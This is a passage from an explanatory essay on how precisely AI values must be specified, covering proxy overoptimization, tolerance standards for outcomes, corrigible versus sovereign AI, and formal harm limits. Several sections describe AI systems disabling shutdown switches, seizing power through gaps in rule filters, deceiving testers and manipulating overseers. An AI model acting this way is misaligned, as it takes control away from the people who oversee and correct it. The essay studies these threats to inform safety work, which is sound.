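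Accuracy can also be a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness, because an accurate model may score outputs too similarly to drive much improvement. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in the scores. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. In their experiments, a proxy with more varied scores sometimes produced a better language model than the true reward did. This result holds for a limited amount of training, and the proxy's errors could still matter if training continued.

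### Trained values in unfamiliar situations

Strong selection takes an agent away from the cases it learned from, so its values have to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, describes experiments on older versions of Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misconduct on a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. But training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score without improving results in separate audits, so a designer who saw only the test score would have overestimated the improvement.

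Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* is more pessimistic. Lindsey's team at Anthropic says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that work on Claude's character frequently affects only a narrow set of contexts. So an error rate measured in those contexts would underestimate the error rate in the situations a strongly optimizing agent seeks out.

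## How good the outcome has to be

Overoptimization curves can show how much true value is likely to be lost by optimizing a proxy, but not how much loss people should accept. That depends on what people want from the future, so setting the tolerance is partly a moral choice.

### Four standards

People who ask whether an AI's values would be good enough may have any of four standards in mind. The percentages in the table are only examples.

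| Standard | A future that barely meets it |
|---|---|
| People survive | Humanity continues, though most people may be miserable |
| People live tolerably | People are safe and fed but have little say, like animals in a decent zoo |
| The future is mostly as good as it could be | 50 percent of the best achievable value |
| The future is close to the best possible | 95 percent of the best achievable value |

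Yudkowsky uses the survival standard in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He would accept an AI without exactly human values if it could carry out some enormously powerful task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that far, and that reducing the risk to below 5 percent would take only slightly more effort.

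Nate Soares, who uses the same threshold, compares it to a randomized program that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time. Running the program about 13,500 times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer 99 percent of the time. But this works only if the errors on different runs are independent, and thousands of copies of an AI with the same flawed values would all make the same mistake. Soares also says that the larger goal is a nearly optimal long-term future, so he uses two of these standards for different purposes.

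The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use gambles to compare futures in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They assign 0 to extinction within a few hundred years and 1 to the best achievable future. A future worth 0.1 is then exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, war has ended and nature has recovered. Their intuition strongly favors getting this future for certain over a 10 percent chance of the best one, which implies that the common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. They argue that this intuition is mistaken.

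Suppose they are right and this future is worth only 0.00001. Its regret is then 0.99999, so it falls far short of both higher standards, although its inhabitants would live far better than people do today. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that such a small number can make a future sound barren, even though all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real.

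Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" would cover the common-sense utopia too, if worth is measured as a share of the best achievable value. His examples are much bleaker, such as a universe of paperclips. But an argument that a near miss loses 99.999 percent of achievable value doesn't show that anyone would die, or even that people would dislike the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate reason to doubt that a near miss would leave people with something decent. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice and will give people a respectable share of resources. It might act nicely for reasons that don't lead to a good future at all.

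### Dearnaley's estimate

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, guessed that human values would fill between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes. He wanted to know how much designers would have to tell an AI about people before they could trust it to, say, cure cancer without harming anyone.

Dearnaley starts with an AI that has unlimited computing power. About ten gigabytes would hold the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed people, and some basic biochemistry. From these the AI could simulate whole societies and study them until it knew human values to any precision. Since no real system could do this, he asks instead how many books a reader of roughly human ability would need.

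| Task | Books | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one species in a zoo | Ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine | 10⁸, or 10⁹ with many pictures |
| Raising a child | About ten times as much as a handful of good parenting books | 10⁸ |
| Looking after humanity | A hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology | 10¹¹, or 10¹² with many pictures |

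The zookeeping figure assumes that people's lives are barely tolerable. Dearnaley concedes that zoo animals don't have a great life and that some species hardly breed in captivity. He would still much prefer such a future to extinction, provided it had a good chance of improving.

Parenting has a higher standard, since most children turn out reasonably well, yet it takes no more bytes. Parents start with instincts and a brain that is good at predicting other people. The AI lacks these, so Dearnaley would give it a language model, and he doesn't count the model's size because developers will build one anyway.

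The library is at least a hundred times longer than the zookeeping shelf, but it doesn't aim for a nearly perfect future. It is a generous allowance for an AI that avoids killing, harming or silencing people and can tell which costs they would accept. Dearnaley gives no figure for the two higher standards. He suspects that a complete model of human values in any useful format might be "truly vast," and he expects the AI to build it up over time, partly by listening to complaints. (Zoo animals can't explain what is wrong, but people can.)

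Bare survival might take much less information. In a forum discussion about aliens who keep humans in a zoo, one participant guessed that a textbook, or perhaps a long chapter, would be enough for most of the humans to survive. Another put the figure between kilobytes and megabytes.

Dearnaley also argues that most of the bytes are of secondary importance. Few mistakes are as dangerous as that of a doctor who has memorized 99.99 percent of a medical textbook but believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds. A fault in an airliner's engines can kill everyone on board, while a fault in its seats or galley rarely does. He guesses that bad parents get 90 percent of parenting right, and that at 99 or 99.9 percent the remaining mistakes only separate good parents from perfect ones. He makes exceptions for machines working near their physical limits and for situations where an intelligent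 opponent is looking for mistakes.

To test the intuition, he imagines humans reviving an extinct alien species and raising its children with the help of the aliens' own books and internet. He puts the chance of a terrible early mistake, such as poisoning the first children with the wrong food, below 10 percent. He thinks it more likely than not that the humans would soon do better than abusive alien parents.

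But a high percentage is safe only if the errors fall where they do little harm. Suppose 1 percent of the 10⁸ bytes are essential, and 0.1 percent of all bytes are wrong at random. About 1,000 essential bytes would be wrong. Designers who knew which bytes were essential could store five copies of each and have the AI use the majority value. This would make the description only 4 percent longer and reduce the expected number of wrong essential bytes to about 0.01. Extra copies wouldn't help if the designers themselves believed in the strychnine cure, because all five would contain the same error.

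The estimate also assumes that the reader already cares. A zookeeper who opens a veterinary manual wants the animals to live, but a poisoner could learn from the same manual. Most of the bytes are facts about how to keep people healthy and content, which a capable AI could discover for itself. The instruction to care about people might be very short, but giving an AI a library doesn't make it care. So the estimate includes a lot of information that isn't about values, and leaves out whatever it takes to make the AI act on human values.

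A modern language model also does not need copies of books it has already read. Dearnaley suggests that a list of trusted sources could replace much of the library. Naming 10,000 books from a catalog of 100 million takes at most about 33 kilobytes, so a description of 10¹² bytes shrinks by a factor of 30 million for a reader who knows the catalog.

Finally, Dearnaley assumes a cautious AI that doesn't transform society faster than it learns what people want. Zookeepers learned partly by trial and error, and they could replace the animals that died. An AI that optimized hard from the start would need a more precise description, for the reasons given in the previous section.

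### Value with and without a ceiling

Whether a future meets either of the two higher standards depends a lot on how value grows with resources. Suppose a civilization could use a billion units of resources, and a common-sense utopia uses ten. If value is proportional to the resources used well, this utopia is worth one hundred-millionth of the best future. If value has a ceiling, and each unit halves the remaining shortfall, the same utopia is worth 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9 percent of the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if it rates many different futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it rates very few that way.

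The two kinds of view can require very different numbers of bits. Suppose the true value function is one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, each of which values only one use of resources, different for each candidate. If value has a ceiling, as in the example, the agent needs zero bits. It can divide the resources equally among the 1,000 uses, giving each a million units, which is enough to bring any candidate almost to its ceiling. If value is proportional to resources, an equal division achieves only a thousandth of the best possible value. By the formula used earlier for phone numbers, achieving half of the best possible value on average takes about 4 bits, and achieving nine-tenths takes about 8.5.

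MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most plausible views are fussy, including many that put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, people can change that value only slightly, and within that small range it is nearly proportional to resources. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

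One way to limit a future's value is to cap the good and bad things separately, then subtract the bad from the good. In the example, a future that uses one unit in a billion for something bad would then lose half its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model is stricter still, since using as little as one resource in 10²² for something bad is enough to keep a future from being mostly great. On such a view, dividing resources among 1,000 uses would be a terrible plan if the true value function counted even one of them as bad.

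The other way is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, so that one bad unit in a billion hardly matters. This view is easygoing, but they find it implausible because, when good and bad nearly balance, a tiny change could turn a future no better than extinction into an almost ideal one. They also object that any view with a ceiling has troubling implications for terrible futures. If there is also a limit to how bad things can get, then in a very bad world the view implies that a small chance of a little happiness is worth a high probability of astronomical suffering. If there is no such limit, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, so extinction may seem preferable.

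These are real problems, but the view that value is proportional to resources has one too. It implies that people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of the best future. Someone who is more confident that this trade would be a mistake than that the objections to the looser tolerance succeed can reasonably keep that tolerance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that future people will have to get many moral questions right. They list thirteen, such as how large a population should be, how to treat digital minds and how to divide up space, and suggest that value is roughly a product of many such factors. A society that scores 90 percent on each of thirteen factors would achieve only about 25 percent of the best possible value. To achieve 90 percent, it would have to score about 99.2 percent on each.

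*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that every factor in this model lies between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent a future worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. The probability of success also depends on whether the questions are linked. If society has an even chance of getting each one right independently, its chance of getting all thirteen right is 1 in 8,192. If all thirteen depend on a single thing, such as how carefully people reason about ethics, the chance could be 1 in 2.

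Even someone who accepts a strict standard needn't maximize the chance of meeting it. A plan with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction is more likely to pass a threshold of 0.5 than a plan that guarantees 0.4, but its expected value is only 0.1. Moorhouse treats making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb, and hopes that following it mostly means taking the same actions that would improve ordinary futures, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

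### When a near miss is worse than a distant one

Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering can tolerate most misses, even one by an agent that has zero bits of information about human values, as long as nothing in the universe it creates can suffer. But bringing the agent's values closer to human ones doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that some near misses could cause far more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, because an AI with almost human values would create many more beings that people would sympathize with.

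In the extreme case, a dropped minus sign makes an AI try to cause suffering. In a milder case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or other disorders. These minds would suffer much less intensely than the victims of a sign error, since the AI isn't trying to make them suffer.

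Tomasik gives a real example of an almost correct message that did more harm than nonsense would have done. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that warned of an attempt to break into Podesta's account. The email was from hackers. The staff member who answered meant to call it "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account.

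A sign error matters more for some values than for others. As a rough calculation, suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth. Giving it this goal does more harm than good in expectation if the chance that a sign error makes it create as much suffering as possible exceeds about one in a million. Someone who wants more happiness has much less to lose from a sign error, at least if suffering doesn't count, because the default future contains only a tiny share of the happiness it could.

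Tomasik expects the risk from near misses to be close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, to rise as people try, and to fall back to zero if they succeed perfectly. But he isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI with roughly human values might know to avoid the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer might simulate minds in agony because the results were useful.

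A perfect match with today's values might not be good enough either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could preserve, amplify and even lock in its moral failures. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on factory farms every year. People who disagree about those animals disagree about the true value function, so they will disagree about which specifications are near misses.

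### Would other people pass?

People's values also differ from one another's, so a limit on how far an AI's values may differ from ours can be tested on people, as Carlsmith does in *An even deeper atheism*. The argument that similar values lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimization sets no minimum difference in values, so it seems to apply to other people as well as to AIs. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty. Classical utilitarians could even disagree among themselves over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure.

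Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people can trust only their present selves, since a book or a love affair might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would.

Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, which he calls a strong and convenient empirical claim. People's selfish wants might be fully satisfied at some point, leaving plenty of resources for more generous aims. He asks whether designers could then give an AI wants that can be fully satisfied too.

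He gives more weight to the balance of power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can impose their ideal universe on the rest. But powerful AI could upset that balance.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that population growth also adds people with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet living among 8 billion people doesn't seem worse than living among 800 million. So different values alone don't make newcomers a threat. The comparison is less reassuring about newcomers who could take over, and the commenter partly concedes this by making an exception for AIs that are warlike or band together against people.

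Someone whose tolerance excludes nearly everyone else's values could accept the result, but would then have to regard almost any human-controlled future as a failure, which few people believe. If you would be content with the future a decent stranger would choose, your tolerance must include that stranger's values.

Yudkowsky's tolerance seems to extend to some other people's values. In 2018 he named the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman as reasonably aligned, and said he was more or less willing for somebody to give them the keys to the universe, expecting them to hand the keys back later. That requires less trust than letting them optimize the universe forever. Some readers still thought he was too trusting, arguing that absolute power corrupts.

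Accepting other people's values also saves bits. If an agent already knew what each of 8 billion people valued, singling out one of them would take 33 bits. If half of all people had acceptable values, naming the first acceptable person on a shared list would take about 2 bits on average. If only one person in a thousand did, it would take about 11. But a tolerance that works for people may not work for AI. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and an AI whose values were as far from someone's as another person's are, by some measure, might differ in ways that no human does.

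### Aligned enough for whom

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides, instead of just whether it is aligned. One of the paper's examples is software that predicts crime from arrest records. Those records reflect where the police patrol more than where crime happens, so the software sends more officers to neighborhoods they already patrol heavily. The officers make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. A police department might consider such software good enough when the residents of those neighborhoods don't.

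The choice between an average tolerance D and a worst-case tolerance ε can determine who bears the loss. Suppose that under one plan, 95 of a town's 100 residents lose nothing and the other five lose 20 points each, while under another plan all 100 lose 2 points each. Limiting the average loss to 1.5 points allows only the first plan, while limiting each resident's loss to 5 points allows only the second. LaCroix criticizes current training on human feedback for aiming at average preferences, which obscures legitimate differences between groups.

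LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for a sufficiently complex goal, because anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true goal would use it to build a better proxy. This seems too strong. Residents can often tell which of two plans is worse for them even when they can't write down what they value, and enough of these comparisons would give designers a partial measure. But even an accurate measure of regret would not determine how much five residents should lose for the sake of the other 95.

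## Goals that tolerate more error than full human values

Designers who can't describe human values precisely enough for an AI to optimize the future could give it a less demanding goal. For example, a town council that can't explain what it wants built on an empty site can still tell an AI agent to follow its instructions, stop on request and leave existing buildings alone. Such a goal leaves out most of what makes a town good to live in. If it also tolerates larger errors, specifying it could take far fewer bits.

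### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that designers might aim for. A sovereign AI pursues exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, so people could safely let it optimize the future with no way to stop it. A corrigible AI doesn't have exactly the right values, but it doesn't seize power, and it usually lets people correct it or shut it down.

Carlsmith builds on this distinction in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published in November 2025. He grants that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless world if an AI optimizes them extremely hard, and that current training methods probably won't get such goals exactly right. So he thinks nobody should use those methods to build a sovereign AI. He thinks designers should aim instead for AI that follows instructions safely, a goal he expects to tolerate much more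 error.

Perfect values wouldn't keep people in control. An AI with exactly the right long-term goals would still have a reason to take over, because flawed and quarreling humans might get in the way of the best outcome. Carlsmith wants to avoid a takeover even by such an AI.

"Corrigible" can mean different things, each requiring a different specification. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith distinguished an AI that lets people correct it from one that obeys like a butler. An AI that refuses to help with an atrocity is not fully obedient, but it might still let people retrain it.

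### Rejecting actions instead of maximizing outcomes

Carlsmith would have the AI ask whether each available action follows its instructions, and reject the action if it doesn't. A commitment to honesty can work this way. An honest person refuses to lie now even if the refusal will lead them to tell five lies later, whereas someone who wanted to minimize lies would tell one now to prevent the five. The honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

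The specification then has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. It has to do this correctly only in the dangerous situations the AI encounters, and even there, some mistakes would make the AI behave oddly without making it seize power.

Carlsmith illustrates this kind of accuracy with image classifiers. A classifier that mistakes an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus may still classify unfamiliar photographs well. Searching for the image it rates most catlike is a much harsher test, like Soares's test of the most facelike image. Carlsmith thinks long-term goals face the harsher test, while a rule against seizing power mostly has to classify actions correctly.

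He also imagines an AI committed to "schmonesty," a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would keep an AI safe, schmonesty might too, as long as the two agree in the cases that matter. Two honest people can likewise disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both still be trustworthy.

In the choice among 1,000 plans, a filter can tolerate an error that ruins a maximizer. An agent that maximizes the proxy always picks the worst plan, because the one bad entry gives that plan the top score. Suppose the agent instead rejects every plan that scores below 5 on the proxy and picks the cheapest of the rest. About 500 plans pass, including the bad one. If cost is unrelated to value, the agent has about a 1 in 500 chance of picking the bad plan.

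The filter also takes fewer bits than a ranking. Marking each plan as acceptable or unacceptable takes at most 1,000 bits, while ranking them all takes about 8,500. (Naming one good plan takes only 10, but a filter still works when the agent's task changes.)

Carlsmith gives no bit count. His evidence is that the AI systems of 2025 followed instructions fairly well in situations somewhat unlike their training. He adds that he has seen no argument for "the fragility of corrigibility" similar to those made for the fragility of value. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change in an AI's criteria for action, invisible in training and testing, would probably lead it to seize power. But the lack of such an argument is weak evidence that the tolerance is generous. The comparison with image classifiers also assumes that the AI isn't deceiving its testers, which Carlsmith treats as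 a separate and serious problem.

### When the main goal works against the filter

The filter worked well in that example because a plan's cost was unrelated to its value. If the bad plan is cheap because it skips the safety inspections, the agent will probably choose it. This is the main difficulty with restricting an AI that pursues ambitious goals. Power helps with almost any goal, so the actions people most need to rule out are often the ones that would serve the AI's goal best.

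An AI that expects to earn 10 points for finishing a task, and none if people switch it off first, can gain by disabling the switch. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quotes a more general claim by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues that almost all rational agents have a reason to preserve their own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than sovereign AI, but they expect the attempt to fail.

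Designers could try to cancel the incentive to resist shutdown by giving the AI 10 points when it shuts down, but this leaves almost no tolerance for error. With 9.9 points, the AI would still gain by resisting, and with 10.1, it would gain by getting itself switched off.

The acceptable range is wider for a penalty on resisting. If an AI could gain 10 points by resisting, any penalty above 10 is enough, provided resistance always triggers it. Carlsmith warns that a penalty can also be too heavy. At 10,000 points, the AI would refuse a 10-point task that had a 0.2 percent chance of counting as resistance. A few hundred points would work, and it takes few bits to specify a number that loosely. But that penalty would not deter an AI that could gain a million points by resisting, so the acceptable range depends on how much power the AI could gain.

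Yudkowsky also argues that powerful agents will act as if they maximize one consistent utility function, because an agent that doesn't can be led through a series of trades that returns it to its original holdings with less money. Rules about actions are hard to reconcile with this view. Carlsmith replies that such losses may be small, and that an agent can have consistent preferences at every moment even if they change over time. He takes a simpler version of this worry more seriously: an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money, so a strong drive to make money gives it a reason to get around the rule.

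Under that pressure, the AI may take the nearest route that the rules still permit. If designers forbid lying, for example, it might take over without technically lying. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to seize power, and the filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one way gets past the filter. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000. If the AI had only ten ways to seize power, the chance would be about 1 percent with the original filter. Carlsmith therefore wants people to limit what an AI can do as well as what it is willing to do, and he is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate capability.

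After Carlsmith's talk, someone asked whether an AI that searched hard through its options would find the cases its rules get wrong. He agreed that intense search is a reason to worry, but hoped it would be less of a problem for rules about actions, because the AI isn't searching for the action that best satisfies them. That answers the worry about the most catlike image, but an AI searching for profit can still come across a gap in the rules, and Carlsmith concedes that AIs with long-term goals have this problem.

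### Approximate corrigibility that corrects itself

Christiano argues that designers only have to get an AI's goal approximately right. His proposed AI acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the AI itself. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to, so designers don't have to balance its incentives for and against shutdown. Christiano thinks even a rough model of a person is enough to predict that they want the button to work and don't want the AI to lie to them. He also expects recognizing that someone is being misled to be easier than devising a clever deception.

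Even if the AI is somewhat wrong about what the overseer wants, it can still tell that the overseer would like it to understand better, so it helps people correct it and tries to build successors with fewer errors. Christiano calls the result a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead to acceptable outcomes.

He doesn't claim this for every AI that accepts correction. An AI might accept it only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and expects cooperation to serve them. In that case, he writes, a slight difference in values would turn the two into adversaries.

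Christiano gives no figure in bits and reports no experiment. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal and also expects nearly corrigible systems to help people improve them. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed, such as benchmarks or training runs.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that this process depends on people finding faults and understanding them. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will find and fix the leaks, but they can't learn there how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers similarly test an AI while it has little control over its situation. Later it may have redesigned parts of itself and thought much harder about what it wants.

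Training an AI not to show a fault can also remove the symptom but leave the cause, and people then lose the evidence they needed. Suppose an AI's errors add up to 10 points, and tests can reveal 8 of them. If each round of correction halves the visible errors, only a quarter of a point is still visible after five rounds, but the 2 points that tests can't reveal haven't changed.

The essay concludes that the approach is nearly certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining flaws that would pass every test, which the essay acknowledges is hard to do without bias. One commenter asked why the AI couldn't report problems as they began to appear. The author replied that most of the examples he or she could think of involve sudden changes, but agreed that a gradual one could give people some warning. Another comment noted that people often lose their religion in stages.

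Christiano grants that an AI that learns to be corrigible can fail in the same ways as other machine learning systems, and that learned corrigibility isn't adequate protection against such failures. He also reports Yudkowsky's concern that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle.

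### Sending a coarse description first

Even if Christiano is right, the AI still needs the same total number of bits, but self-correction lets people supply some of them later. Suppose the basin includes every AI that knows the ten value weights from the earlier example with a typical error of 4 points or less. The designers then need to supply only 20 of the 50 bits at the start, and the AI can get the other 30, which reduce the error to half a point, from people over time.

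Sending the description in two parts takes no extra bits here because of a property called successive refinement. William Equitz and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that a source has this property exactly when the best coarse description can be derived from the best fine one without looking at the source again. Bell-curve weights with squared error have this property, and so do the 100 yes-or-no questions, where the first 50 bits leave about 11 answers wrong and another 42 bits reduce that to one.

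Other descriptions don't divide so neatly. Suppose a weight lies anywhere between 0 and 1. A worst-case tolerance of 1/4 requires the agent to know which half of the range the weight is in, which takes 1 bit. A tolerance of 1/6 requires it to know which third, which takes 1.58 bits. But the middle third overlaps both halves, so an agent that already knows the half needs another 0.92 bits on average to learn the third, for a total of 1.92. Nobody knows whether human values divide neatly, but designers might willingly accept a few extra bits to be able to start with a coarse version.

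A more serious problem is that the theorem is about descriptions, but an AI acts between messages. In the earlier example of a town that wants either housing or a library, an agent that has received no bits builds a park. It could learn which building the town wants from a single bit, but by then the park occupies the site. An agent that expected a second message could have left the site empty.

The first version must not cause irreversible harm. If it has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything people value, no later message can bring the expected loss below 10 percent. It must also allow correction, since an AI that stops accepting messages keeps its coarse values forever. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* describes a similar standard, in which the first version only has to be good enough for its self-correction to end in exactly the right place. This standard tolerates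 large errors in the AI's initial values, but not in whatever makes it correct them.

The first message should therefore be more precise about the weights that can't be left until later. Suppose two of the ten weights determine how the AI treats irreversible harm and correction. The designers could use five bits for each of those and one bit for each of the other eight. That takes 18 bits, fewer than the message that specifies all ten weights equally coarsely, and reduces the typical error on those two weights to half a point.

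### A short list of limits

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) proposed that a first version could consist mainly of limits on harm. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden) starts from a detailed model that predicts the effects of an AI's plans. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable, measurable features of those predictions that can feasibly be kept near zero, and that humanity is very likely to be safe if all of them stay there.

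*Safety First*, a collection of statements on the subject, gives the example that you don't have to understand music to know that your hearing is safe below 80 decibels. For someone who already has a sound meter, choosing a limit to the nearest decibel between 0 and 127 takes 7 bits, far fewer than describing good music would take.

Dalrymple hoped to define harm to people as crossing certain boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. He thought this could protect people from violence and pandemics. It probably wouldn't let the AI prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The aim is to avoid catastrophe, perhaps do a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and gain time to specify the rest of human values. According to one explanation of his plan, such limits could keep people safe for a few weeks, but relying on them for decades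 could be risky.

A commenter on *Safety First* guessed that a manual on how not to kill the orangutans in your care would take a few hundred pages at most, and that much of it would apply to humans too. The commenter contrasted about 100 kilobytes of such material with the terabytes people have written about human values, at least 10 million times as much text. But the manual would be written for a reader who already understands words like "injury." The commenter also noted that a language model can absorb the terabytes, so the shorter material is an advantage only if people want to build a mathematical framework around it.

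Dalrymple wants a mathematical framework. Asked why anyone should trust a long formal specification, he said that the right concepts might make it surprisingly compact. He also pointed out that Google's code runs to several billion lines and that at least three people have reviewed each line. The Google example suggests that people can manage a long specification, but it isn't evidence that a short one exists.

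The limits also depend on the model that predicts whether a plan will break them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, proposes a verifier that checks an AI against a world model and a safety specification. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to be complete. A limit on noise requires a model of sound, while a limit on deaths from pandemics requires models of disease, travel and human behavior. The bits in these models describe facts instead of values, and AI could collect many of them, but a mistake could still lead the verifier to approve a harmful plan.

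ARIA, a British government research agency, funded a program based on this approach. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a plan to develop specialized AI for the program because ordinary AI systems were improving so quickly. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has also become less likely. The program now develops tools for proving that software and physical systems meet their specifications. This work can show how well formal limits protect a firewall or a power grid, but not whether a short list of such limits would keep humanity safe. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over the work of finding proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications, which people have to check carefully.

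### How many bits "harm" and "correction" need

*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* describes the objection that no finite list of rules would guarantee safety. Crossing a person's boundary can help them, as when a surgeon operates, and an AI could let people die without crossing any boundary. For example, it could run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to do so themselves, then stop maintaining it.

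Someone replied that the patient consents to surgery, and that the AI would be breaking a promise to support people. Both answers are reasonable, but they add consent and promises to the list of things to specify. The same person also conceded that consent doesn't always excuse crossing a boundary. Another objection was that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. The suggested answer was to minimize the total number of violations, but then the AI would be weighing outcomes again, and it might commit one violation to prevent several others.

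Comparing harm with what would happen if the AI did nothing doesn't solve the problem either. Ammann gives an example of a specification that limits how likely a harmful outcome is, relative to doing nothing. This works when the danger comes from what an AI does. But when people depend on the AI for maintenance, doing nothing means stopping that maintenance, so the designers have to choose a different baseline.

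Designing an AI to accept correction has similar difficulties. The AI could accept every correction while influencing people never to ask for the ones they needed. Harms's proposal therefore rules out manipulating people as well as disobeying them. But the AI then needs to tell manipulation from honest advice, and that distinction may depend on much of what people value.

An AI that has learned these concepts from human writing may need only a pointer to them, and picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits. Since 20 bits would also pick out "good," why should designers settle for "corrigible"? Carlsmith answers that optimizing the world for goodness would probably require a much more exact concept than behaving corrigibly would.

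Dalrymple has since become more optimistic about goodness itself. *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes his turn from formal verification to moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths. In *Dialogue*, also from 2026, he says that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good instead of merely imitating human values, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought. The other participant disagrees because the models give contradictory moral answers when a question is reworded. Dalrymple acknowledges that the models still often try to deceive their users. A 20-bit pointer to goodness is of little use if the AI's idea of goodness changes with the wording, or if the AI understands goodness but doesn't act on it.
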